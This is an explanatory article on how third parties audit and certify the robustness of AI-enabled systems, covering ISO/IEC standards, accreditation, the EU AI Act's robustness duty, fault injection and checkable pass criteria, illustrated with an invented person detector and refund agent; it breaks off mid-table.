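# Certifying the robustness of AI-enabled systems: audit criteria and fault testing

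## What a robustness certificate states and who issues it

A robustness certificate is a third party's formal statement that software with an AI component continues to behave acceptably when its inputs, hardware, data or connected services go wrong. Suppliers show such certificates to customers, insurers and regulators. A certificate's title rarely tells them what they can conclude from it, because organisations sell several quite different services as AI certification, some of which involve no test of the product. Buyers can sensibly start with the questions recommended at the end of *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, a trade-press report published by Biometric Update in October 2026: what the assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the assessing, and what others will recognise the result for.

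Two invented systems serve as examples. The first is a camera-based person detector that stops a machine when somebody comes too close. The factory owner who buys it wants to know whether the machine still stops when dust covers the lens. The second is a language-model agent, a program in which a text-generating model also chooses and carries out actions. An online shop uses it to pay refunds, and the shop's owner wants to know whether it issues the same refund twice when the payment service responds late.

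### Robustness, faults and failures

Both products are AI-enabled systems, meaning software in which at least one AI component contributes to the system's behaviour, together with the data, services and hardware it needs. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability of such a system to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when relevant inputs or operating conditions change. Someone therefore has to write down the acceptable behaviour and the relevant changes before anyone can check a claim that a system is robust.

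Evidence that a system withstands one kind of change does not show that it withstands the others. In an example from the same paper, an image classifier must keep a minimum accuracy when testers add random noise of a stated strength to the pictures; blur, fog and changes of lighting each need a separate test. A robustness claim therefore names the system version, the conditions, the behaviour that must continue and the pass mark. The conditions may be accidents, such as a failing sensor, or deliberate attacks, and a system that copes with one may do badly with the other.

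Engineers use "fault", "error" and "failure" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. If a kitchen oven has a cracked temperature sensor, the crack is the fault, meaning the defect or disturbance that starts the trouble. The oven's controller then stores a temperature of 150 degrees when the real temperature is 220, and that wrong internal state is the error. The burnt cake is the failure, meaning wrong behaviour that is visible from outside. A fault does not always lead to a failure. For example, a controller that compares two sensors might detect the disagreement and switch the heating off. If the display keeps showing 150 and no alarm sounds, the failure is silent, meaning that the result is wrong but no error message appears.

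Fault injection means introducing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. A tester might unplug the oven's sensor while the heating is on, smear the detector's lens, or delay the payment service's replies to the refund agent and count the payments.

### Tests, audits and certificates

A test produces an observation of one system at one time. For example, a tester unplugs an oven's sensor and observes that the heating cuts out after four seconds. In an audit, the auditor judges whether test results, logs, monitoring records and documentation together support the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues add that the auditor must state the scope and limits of that judgement.

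*Accreditation and certification*, a Swiss government guide for small firms on kmu.admin.ch, describes certification as written confirmation from a third party that a product, process, system or person meets a set of existing requirements. The certificate comes at the end of the process and reduces the test results, which may cover ten thousand runs, to a single judgement. A buyer who worries about a particular fault should therefore ask for the audit report and the test results.

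Certificates and reports also differ in their object, and the international standards for the bodies that issue them differ accordingly.

| Document | What the issuer examined | Standard for the issuer | What a reader may conclude about robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | One version of a system under stated conditions | ISO/IEC 17025, for laboratories | What happened in those runs |
| Product or system certificate | A named product, process or service, against written requirements | ISO/IEC 17065 | That it met the requirements, which may or may not include robustness |
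| Management-system certificate | How an organisation runs its AI work | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | Nothing about how a particular system behaves |

### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a system is robust

The management-system certificate is easy to misread, partly because of its name. In ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, "management system" means a set of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and controls, not software.

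Certifiers who audit against ISO/IEC 42001 follow ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published as an AI-specific supplement to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reprints many of the clauses in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), including several about products. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes and services. The certifier must keep its mark off products, packaging and laboratory test reports, and must bind the client by contract not to imply that the certifier has certified a product.

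A robustness claim specifies a system version, conditions, behaviour and a pass mark. The list of certificate contents in NABCB's checklist includes none of these, which is why the rules are so strict. It covers the client, its sites, the standard, the dates, the scope of activities, and the version of the "statement of applicability", the document that defines the scope and records which controls the client applies.

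Suppose the maker of the hypothetical detector holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The auditors checked that the firm assesses its risks and has identified the controls it needs. They may well have looked at a record of tests with dusty lenses to sample how the process works, but they did not have to run those tests or set a pass mark for them. The firm's records could therefore be impeccable even if the detector misses one person in fifty.

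The certificate is still somewhat useful to the factory owner. It is decent evidence that the firm has a testing process and someone responsible for it, so the owner knows what to ask for next. ISO adds that ISO/IEC 42006 can fit into broader schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. Such a product scheme would need its own technical requirements and tests.

### Who checks the certifiers

Anyone can issue a certificate, so accreditation serves as a safeguard. An official body confirms that a certifier or laboratory is competent to carry out particular tasks. National bodies such as DAkkS in Germany, UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States accredit certifiers. The Global Accreditation Cooperation, which has taken over the roles of two older international organisations, provides the common framework. ISO neither accredits certifiers nor issues certificates, so a supplier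 who advertises an "ISO certificate" got it from someone else.

An accreditation covers a stated task, and the buyer needs to know which. Laboratories are accredited against ISO/IEC 17025, which covers competence in testing and calibration. Bodies that certify products, processes and services are accredited against ISO/IEC 17065, which BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies certifying products, processes and services* summarises as requirements for competence, consistent operation and impartiality. For certifiers of AI management systems, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the governing documents. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits shows that a firm can audit organisations, but it doesn't show that the firm can measure how often a detector misses people.

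Impartiality rules limit what else a certifier may sell. Under ISO/IEC 42006, as NABCB reprints it, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. Product schemes can similarly separate testing from certification decisions. Biometric Update's *Fime launches mDL certification scheme for wallets, readers* reports that Fime, a testing company, plans to keep certification decisions for digital driving licences apart from its testing and advisory work, and uses laboratories that operate under ISO/IEC 17025 principles.

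The field still has no agreed method for certifying AI systems themselves. ISO lists ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for people who design certification schemes, as a draft, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. The finished document will offer guidance on building a scheme, so scheme owners will probably keep choosing their own technical requirements, and two certificates that both mention robustness may rest on quite different tests.

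### What the auditor could see

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the supplier opens up. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

- With **black-box access**, the auditor sends inputs to the system and studies the outputs.
- **White-box access** opens the internals. For a neural network these include the weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input), and the auditor may also retrain the model.
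- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

Grey-box access is anything between black and white.

An auditor with black-box access can run test sets and search for harmful inputs by hand or by automated trial and error. More efficient attacks require access to the model's internals because they use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would shift the output. Casper and colleagues raise two further problems with testing outputs alone: the auditor cannot study an input filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

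*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit and lets them easily repeat their queries. Outputs show how the system behaved on the inputs tested, which documents alone cannot do, but there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Fault injection requires more than either paper's categories suggest. An auditor with black-box access can blur the images that go into the detector, but needs access to the detector's internals to corrupt its weights. Making a payment service respond late requires a test installation and permission to break things in it, and documentation can't substitute for either. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their access and methods. For a robustness certificate, that disclosure should include a list of the parts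 the auditor was able to disturb.

Management-system auditors may also be denied information they need. Before an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the certifier must ask the client which information it will withhold, including source code and raw data. Under NABCB's text of the rule, if the certifier concludes that it cannot audit adequately without this information, the audit cannot take place until the client grants suitable access.

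### What suppliers can buy in late 2026

Much of the public information about current schemes comes from the firms that sell them. The closest thing to a robustness certificate for a particular system is probably TRUSTED AI, an Austrian scheme. It is run by TRUSTIFAI, a joint venture of the certifier TÜV AUSTRIA, the Software Competence Center Hagenberg and the Johannes Kepler University Linz. According to the company statement in APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), the assessors examine robustness and reliability alongside performance figures, secure software development and data protection, and check whether the system demonstrably has the quality its defined application needs.

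A client can go from an initial assessment through gap analyses and technical inspections to a certificate from TÜV AUSTRIA. TÜV AUSTRIA issues the certificate and also part-owns the firm that prepares clients for it, so a buyer may reasonably ask how the partners keep the two roles separate. The partners report numerous completed projects but give no figures.

Biometric Update describes three assessments that the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced on 14 October 2026. One is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems, such as software that identifies people at a distance. BSI reviews the technical documentation and the provider's quality management using the procedure in Annex VII of the EU AI Act. The pilot helps providers prepare for certification, but BSI cannot yet issue the formal certificate. Only a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for the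 task, can do so, and BSI is still working towards designation.

Accreditation alone does not make a certifier a notified body. BSI (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation council had granted it temporary accreditation for this work, two weeks after DEKRA (2026), a testing and certification company, announced its own accreditation. Neither had announced designation as a notified body by the time of the October report.

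BSI's performance assessment for language models covers finished applications such as chatbots, with the supplier's own data, prompts and safeguards in place. Testers can measure the correctness of answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and the quality of summaries. These measurements describe how the application performs in normal operation. A tester could also run a fault test by repeating them while a connected service is down, but buyers should not assume that the tester did so.

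BSI's risk-management assessment is for products that need no mandatory third-party check. The supplier receives a technical report, a BSI mark and a certificate that refers to two risk-management documents, the US government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. The certificate is more specific to the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because BSI examines how the supplier controls the risks of one system. The assessment still covers risk control, so a buyer has to look elsewhere for failure rates.

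TÜV SÜD has announced a partnership with QuantPi, a German firm that tests AI systems without access to model parameters or training data and reports results with confidence limits. TÜV SÜD intends to use those results as evidence in conformity assessment, starting with robots and other machines. This would suit the invented detector, because confidence limits indicate how far the true rate of missed people may lie from the rate in the test, provided the test conditions resemble the factory. TÜV SÜD describes QuantPi's quality management as aligned with ISO/IEC 17025, which is a weaker claim than accreditation under that standard, and the announcement contains no test results.

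Two German efforts are more modest or at an earlier stage. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) presents a voluntary quality standard for low-risk AI, which VDE developed with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab and others. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the Federal Office for Information Security, also abbreviated BSI, published a draft audit framework called A5 in 2026 and invited comments until 31 August.

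### Certificates for language-model agents

The shop with the refund agent could consider certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Schellman (2026), an audit firm, announced in February that it had become the first authorised auditor. AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence. BSI also offers an audit of operational controls for the certificate, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. The evaluations involve thousands of adversarial scenarios, which AIUC derives from real incidents, and testers re-examine the agent's behaviour every quarter. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, agreed to show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of providers.

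These tests examine an agent's behaviour much more directly than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* mentions tests for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and adversarial attacks, and the client receives a report of the evaluation results with the certificate. However, an attack, such as a customer trying to trick the agent into giving a refund, needs a different test from a fault, such as a payment service timing out halfway through a refund. The shop should check that the report specifically mentions such timeouts.

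The certifier's independence is also an open question. AIUC owns the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance for agents. An insurer has good reason to test carefully, since it pays when an agent fails, but it may also earn more when more agents qualify. Schellman and BSI are accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, but that accreditation does not by itself cover their work on AIUC-1. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* treats the certificate as a claim whose credibility is not yet established, which seems fair for a scheme this young.

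Singapore instead accredits the testers. Its AI Tester Accreditation Programme opened on 14 October 2026 with five firms, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *我国推AI代理测试指南助企业识别风险 五家测试公司获认证*. Each accreditation lasts one year and covers only the kinds of testing the firm has shown it can do. On the same day, the authorities released a starter kit for testing agents. The Straits Times' *New Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* describes checks on the tools an agent used, the data it reached, the permissions it respected and the safeguards around it. The kit is guidance, and companies that follow it do not receive a certificate.

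### Where the law requires an assessment

Most of these services are voluntary, but the EU AI Act requires third-party assessment before some high-risk systems can enter the market. Providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI-based safety components of products among the high-risk uses, so the person detector may count as high-risk, though the refund agent probably does not. Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness, and Owotogbe and colleagues note that a company that breaches its duties as a provider may be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

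The EU has postponed these duties through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometrics, the deadline moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Biometric Update). For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the deadline is now 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives both new dates.

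A new European standard may cause the same misunderstanding as ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announces BS EN 18286:2026, on quality management under the Act, and presents it as giving a presumption of conformity. The standard concerns the provider's organisation, so a detector's maker could follow it fully and still have to show separately that the detector works with a dusty lens.

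The United Kingdom has concentrated on the market for assurance. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in this market and valued it at about £1.01 billion in 2024. Buyers cannot easily tell good providers from bad ones, and techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation Launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance roadmap* lists the remedies the government proposed: a consortium to draw up a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, work on auditors' access to information, and an innovation fund. Professional certification, probably for auditors first, would follow. The roadmap dates from the Starmer government of 2024 to 2026, and the present government may have different plans.

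The recent US state laws that bear on AI audits concern developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and do not set robustness tests for products such as the detector or the refund agent. One such law, New York's RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

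## Criteria an auditor can check

Under Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" that occur within it or in its surroundings. An auditor cannot pass or fail a product on that phrase alone, because it gives no failure rate or fault size. To judge whether a product is as resilient "as possible", the auditor would also have to compare it with the best one its maker could have built, which depends on the technology available at the time and how much the maker should have spent.

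Suppose the invented person detector misses one approaching person in fifty when dust covers the lens. The maker argues that no camera can do better in that much dust, and the auditor replies that a second camera would help. Article 15(4) mentions redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require a second camera. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which does not settle the dispute either.

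Researchers also measure how noise, blur or a shift in the data affects a model's performance, and the Act's term "inconsistencies" does not neatly match any of these. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to narrow this gap between the Act's legal terms and machine-learning research.

Article 13 gives the auditor slightly more to check, because it requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. An auditor can check that the instructions state this level and that the test records support it, but the provider chooses the level.

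### From a duty to a criterion

A criterion is checkable if two competent auditors with the same access would reach the same verdict. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) states that a criterion must specify which aspect of performance should remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and what environment it operates in.

For the invented refund agent, a criterion might read: "If the payment service takes more than 30 seconds to reply, the agent issues no second payment for the same order in any of 500 test runs." An auditor can check this by delaying the replies in a test installation and counting the payments. The law doesn't set the 30 seconds, the 500 runs or the limit of zero repeat payments, so whoever chose them should be able to explain why.

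The criterion is also much narrower than the duty. An agent that meets it could still refund the wrong customer when the order database returns an old record. Auditors therefore need many narrow criteria for one broad duty, and those criteria will never cover all of it.

Auditors can check a criterion by reading documents, re-running the supplier's tests, or observing the system while a fault is present. Reading takes little effort and shows what the supplier planned and recorded. Re-running the tests shows whether the recorded figures are reproducible, but it repeats any mistake in the tests' design. Observation gives the most direct evidence about the product, but auditors usually have time to observe only a few faults.

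### The planned European standard

Since 1985, the EU has limited its product laws to essential requirements and left technical detail to European standards, according to the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard becomes "harmonised" once the Commission publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then treat a product that follows the standard as compliant with the parts of the law the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. Robustness is one of the ten areas in which the Commission requested standards for the AI Act, according to its *General FAQ*.

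The draft European standard expected to cover robustness was prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness". The Serbian standards institute, ISS, records that a comment period on it closed on 6 January 2026. JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, appears to have divided up the work since then. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency". DIN, the German standards body, still uses the old title in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entry for Part 2, but the abstract there describes a transparency standard, with a draft listed for January 2027.

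DIN now lists robustness as a separate project, "Part 5: Robustness", with the planned number EN 18229-5 and a start date of 4 August 2026. "Part 4: Accuracy" has the same start date. The entry for Part 5 shows no draft. A supplier who claims to follow prEN 18229-2 on robustness is therefore probably using a superseded draft, and the buyer should ask for the draft's date.

Other parts of the series are further along. The draft on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out in May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national bodies and the public comment. The enquiry on human oversight ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that allows a draft to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry. The committee then deals with the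 comments in the next version. If it does this with Part 5, it might not address objections to a weak criterion until the second edition.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December. Complying with the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 but not Article 15.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly to allow more time for the standards to be ready, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. The standards may still be late. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* gives April 2027 as the expected date for several of them and reports that the Commission is drafting interim guidance.

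When Part 5 appears, auditors should read its Annex ZA first to see how much of Article 15(4) the standard addresses. In the logging draft, the annex of that name relates the standard to the legal requirements it aims to cover. Part 5 will probably contain few numerical pass marks. The logging draft applies to every sector, and *Lost in Vagueness* criticises the planned standards for aiming to cover so much without giving providers the range of technical options that the Commission requested.

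### Who writes the standard

Who sits on the committee matters because its members may decide how demanding the criteria are. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, complained to the European Ombudsman that JTC 21 does not disclose its members or the interests they represent, that the minutes of its working group are not public, and that big technology companies dominate it. The Commission had earlier told the organisation that it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. It replied to the complaint that seven of its officials follow the work as observers. They have no vote and do not draft.

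The Commission also said that it checks whether a finished standard matches the law and the original request, but that it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that does. A lenient robustness criterion might therefore pass the review as long as it formally addresses Article 15. Outsiders can hardly tell whether the committee is writing lenient criteria without seeing its minutes or its members' affiliations.

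On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had proposed wider changes to standard-setting in October. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, these include new transparency duties, free access to standards developed under EU law, and clearer rules on "common specifications", which can stand in for standards that are not ready. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal.

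### Criteria already in use

Until Part 5 is published, auditors can borrow criteria from several existing documents, which differ in how much they leave the supplier to decide.

On 10 December 2025, AESIA, the Spanish agency that supervises AI, revised its guide to the EU AI Act's robustness requirement (AESIA, 2025). The guide came out of Spain's regulatory sandbox, a pilot in which companies and authorities tried out the Act's requirements together. It is not binding, and AESIA planned to update it after the AI Omnibus passed.

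AESIA breaks robustness down into five properties:

- **Reliability** is consistency between earlier and later results.
- **Stability** limits how far the output may change when the input varies within a given range.
- **Sensitivity** also concerns changes in output, usually with a numerical limit and a known correct value for comparison. AESIA's example is an insulin pump that must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses.
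- **Relevance** concerns which inputs drive the output, so that a reviewer can see whether the system relies on the right factors.
- **Reachability** applies to agents and asks whether a series of actions leads to the intended goal or to a state the agent must avoid.

Reachability suits the refund agent because a double payment is a state to avoid. The other properties mostly compare outputs with inputs, so checking them alone would not show what the agent does after a timeout.

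The guide includes a worked example for software that identifies false reports. The risk analysis shows that a few keywords might cause the software to misclassify a report, and that treating a true report as false is especially serious. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, randomly changes 5% of the words in each using a general Spanish vocabulary, and compares the classifications.

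An auditor can repeat this procedure, but the provider still has to state how many classifications may change, because the 5% is only the size of the disturbance. Random replacement can also alter a report's meaning. If "stole" becomes "bought", for example, the system may be right to change its answer. The auditor should therefore read a sample of the altered reports before treating every changed classification as an error.

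AESIA also notes that tests of this sort are local, meaning that they cover only the neighbourhood of the examples tested. If a classifier still recognises one picture of a car after a rotation of five degrees, that does not show it will recognise another picture rotated by the same amount. AESIA suggests making the local tests as extensive as possible.

Under Criterion 102 of *Statement 28*, part of the Australian government's rules for its own agencies, agencies must test safety measures through negative testing (giving the system inputs it should reject), failure testing and fault injection. Criterion 101 covers response times and resource use under load, and Criterion 103 covers long stress tests, edge cases and extreme conditions. Under Criterion 104, agencies "should" also have testers attack the system.

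The rules require agencies to test but contain no pass marks. Under a literal reading, an agency could meet Criterion 102 by injecting one fault and reporting that the system failed. An auditor can easily establish that a test took place, but to support a certificate, the auditor would have to add a list of faults and an acceptable response to each one.

The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue behind the TRUSTED AI certificate comes closest to setting a pass mark. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes three things an auditor needs to assess performance: a precise statistical definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that domain. The paper explains the method well, but it is not an independent evaluation, because several of its authors work for TÜV AUSTRIA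 or TRUSTIFAI, which sell the assessments.

The definition of the domain carries much of the weight. Schweighofer and colleagues use the standard formula for the risk of a model *f*:

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here *x* is an input, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the penalty for the model's answer. The term *p(x)* is how often each input occurs, and *p(y | x)* is how likely each answer is to be correct for that input. So R(f) is the average penalty per case, and common inputs count for more than rare ones.

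An average over the whole domain can hide a lack of robustness to a particular disturbance. Suppose that the invented detector misses 0.1% of people when the lens is clean and 5% when it is dusty, and that the lens is dusty 2% of the time. The overall miss rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5%, or about 0.2%. The detector would pass a requirement of at most 0.5% despite its 5% miss rate with a dusty lens. The auditor should therefore ask for a separate minimum performance requirement for each important disturbance. If the domain definition leaves out dust, the test samples will contain none, and the test will not measure how dust affects the detector.

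The Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certifier CertX developed CertAInty, a Swiss scheme whose criteria cover reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight. Each area has detailed objectives, which the scheme links to "means of compliance", the methods and metrics a supplier can use to show that it has met the objectives. These links tell an auditor which test to re-run, but the auditor still needs a figure to compare the result with.

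The ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks also provides methods. Part 2 covers mathematical proofs, and a draft of Part 3 covers statistical methods. A supplier who uses either still has to specify what result would be good enough.

### Industrial safety and aviation

The detector's maker will probably also have to address functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly. ISO/IEC 22440 is meant to set functional safety requirements for systems that involve AI. In a 2024 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, it was an approved work item for a technical specification, which is an early stage of drafting. A supplier who cites the series should name the part and the edition, because an auditor cannot check a product against a work item.

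Aviation regulators have long tied numerical targets to the severity of the harm. For large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure must have an average probability of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody could demonstrate such a rate for a neural network by counting failures, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, therefore also sets objectives for how developers define the operating domain, manage data, and train and verify a model. Its 2024 concept paper pairs these objectives with anticipated means of compliance, and in November 2025 the agency opened its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for consultation.

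### What practitioners want from an audit

Owotogbe and colleagues tried to bring together what researchers and practitioners expect of a robustness audit. They searched three academic databases for work published between January 2019 and February 2026, found 2,690 records, and added 200 from Google Scholar. Of these 2,890 records, 74 met their conditions for relevance and quality.

They derived 43 "meta-requirements" from the 74 studies and grouped them into 16 categories. Each is something that any method of auditing robustness should support, whatever technique it uses. Because the meta-requirements apply to audits, a product cannot pass or fail them. A certifier could use them to check its own procedure for gaps, for instance whether the procedure defines the parts of the system under audit and determines when a change calls for a new assessment.

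Owotogbe and colleagues then asked 128 practitioners to rate all 43 requirements, which gave 5,504 ratings and 586 substantive comments. Respondents agreed or strongly agreed in 81.20% of the ratings. The researchers classified 41 of the requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported. The comments led them to add a 44th, on external components and supply-chain dependencies, which therefore has no ratings. This requirement matters for products like the refund agent, which may depend on a payment service and a language model that other companies can change without asking the shop.

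The study provides a good checklist for planning an audit but weak evidence that such an audit would work. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real robustness audits. Only 8.31% of the people invited to the survey responded, which implies about 1,540 invitations, and they may care more about auditing than those who did not respond. About 40% of them had less than a year of relevant experience. Sensible general statements also get high agreement easily, since few professionals would object to documenting the limits of an audit.

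The researchers acknowledge that their literature search may also have missed relevant work. To limit irrelevant results, they searched only for studies that mentioned both practitioners (or similar groups) and interviews or surveys. A purely technical paper on fault injection, for example, could easily lack those words.

### Twelve criteria and how to check them

An auditor could combine the Spanish, Australian and Austrian criteria with the concerns of Owotogbe and colleagues into a working list like the one below. The examples refer to the two invented systems.

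| Criterion | Evidence | How the auditor checks it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim identifies the exact version of the system | Build record, settings, list of connected services | Read the record; observe which version is running | Unannounced changes by outside suppliers |
| The operating domain has measurable limits | Domain description, data from the site | Read; compare with a sample of real inputs | Conditions that nobody recorded |
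| The fault list follows from a risk assessment | Risk assessment, incident records | Read; trace each serious risk to a test | Faults that nobody thought of |
| The supplier fixed the pass marks before testing and gave reasons | Dated and approved test plan | Read; compare dates with the test logs | Whether the reasons are good enough |
| Test data are independent of training data | Records of where the data came from | Re-run a search for duplicates | Subtler overlap, such as pictures from the same shift |
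| Normal performance meets its minimum | Test results and test data | Re-run a sample | Cases too rare to appear in the data |
| Performance meets a separate minimum under each disturbance | Results by type and strength, such as dust or blur | Re-run with altered inputs | Other strengths and combinations |
| The system reaches a safe state after a fault | Video or log of the machine stopping | Observe while a tester unplugs the camera | The same fault at another moment |
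| The system reports the fault, so the failure is not silent | Alarm record, time-stamped log | Observe the alarm; read the log | Whether staff would respond at night |
| A delayed outside service causes no harmful action | Payment records from the test installation | Observe with delayed replies; count refunds | How the real service behaves in an outage |
| The system keeps working under heavy load and over time | Load-test results, memory use, response times | Re-run the load test | Wear and gradual change over months |
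| A relevant change triggers a new assessment | Change procedure, past change records | Read; follow several past changes from start to finish | Whether the supplier will keep to the procedure |

Some of these checks need more than black-box access. The search for duplicates, for example, requires the training data. If the supplier refuses access, the auditor should mark the criterion as unchecked in the report rather than accept a written assurance in place of the test.

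The last column also helps the buyer. A factory that runs at night with one operator might care more about the response to an alarm than about the load test, and could arrange its own drill.

### Common thresholds or a threshold for each system

Certifiers have to decide whether all products should meet the same pass mark or each should have its own. A common pass mark makes certificates easier to compare. If one detector has to find 99% of people through a stated amount of dust and another only 95%, a buyer has to study both reports to notice the difference. The strongest reason for a common pass mark is probably that it prevents suppliers from choosing one their product already meets.

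However, the same failure rate can represent very different levels of safety. A 1% rate may be tolerable if each failure means that the refund agent passes a difficult case to a human, but not if it means that a detector fails to stop a press. *Lost in Vagueness* argues more generally that the use case, the data and the model all shape which disturbances are relevant and which tests make sense. A common threshold would also need a common test. Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evaluations differ in their disturbances, severity, data and metrics, so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

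Fixed numbers also pose a legal problem, because Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible, and what is possible changes as the technology improves. A figure that looks strict in 2027 may be easy to reach by 2030, and suppliers would have little commercial reason to exceed it. A standards committee could revise the figure, but the Commission's October proposal aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, which is still slow for AI.

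Thresholds set for each system avoid these problems but give the supplier more influence. AESIA expects providers to document their metrics and thresholds, and a provider could write a careful justification for a weak threshold. The TÜV AUSTRIA approach is a reasonable compromise because the minimum has to follow from the risk. It works only if the certifier challenges the risk assessment, since a supplier who understates the harm will arrive at a lower minimum.

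On balance, certifiers should standardise the procedure and let most pass marks vary. Every supplier would define the domain, report each disturbance separately and set the pass marks before testing, and someone outside the company would approve those marks. Common minimums make sense for narrow groups of products with similar surroundings and similar harm, such as person detectors beside industrial presses. Refund agents vary more between shops in how much they can pay out and how easily staff can reverse a mistake, so a shop owner should ask who chose the pass mark and what loss they had in mind.

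## Writing the claim and the list of faults

An auditor who starts from the available tests will certify whatever those tests measure. In the invented person detector example, dust, oil mist and loose cables are more likely to affect the factory camera than random noise, but noise is a tempting first test because free software can add it to thousands of photographs in an afternoon. Owotogbe and colleagues advise auditors to choose a tool that suits the claim, the component and the type of input, and to report its version, settings and known limitations.

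Starting from the claim takes more work, because somebody may have to design a test for a fault that has no standard one, such as a dusty lens. Where a standard test fits the claim, the auditor should use it. The claim still has to come first, because a supplier who writes it after seeing the results can word it to avoid the failures.

### From "robust to sensor problems" to a testable claim

If the detector's maker advertises it as "robust to sensor problems", two auditors could follow that wording and reach opposite verdicts. One might unplug the camera, see the machine stop and pass the product, while another might smear grease on the lens, see the detector miss somebody and fail it. The wording leaves open what the problems are, how bad they may get and what the detector should do about them.

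A testable version might read: "Version 3.2 of the detector, with the supplied camera and computer, stops the press within 0.5 seconds of an adult crossing the yellow line in at least 99.9% of approaches, even when dust blocks up to 20% of the light entering the lens. If camera images freeze or stop arriving, the press stops within 0.5 seconds in every trial." The full claim has seven parts. Both systems are invented, and their figures are illustrative.

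| Part of the claim | Person detector | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software 3.2, its model file and camera settings | Agent 1.8, its instructions and the dated version of the language model |
| Boundary | From the lens to the stop signal | From the customer's message to the payment request and the log |
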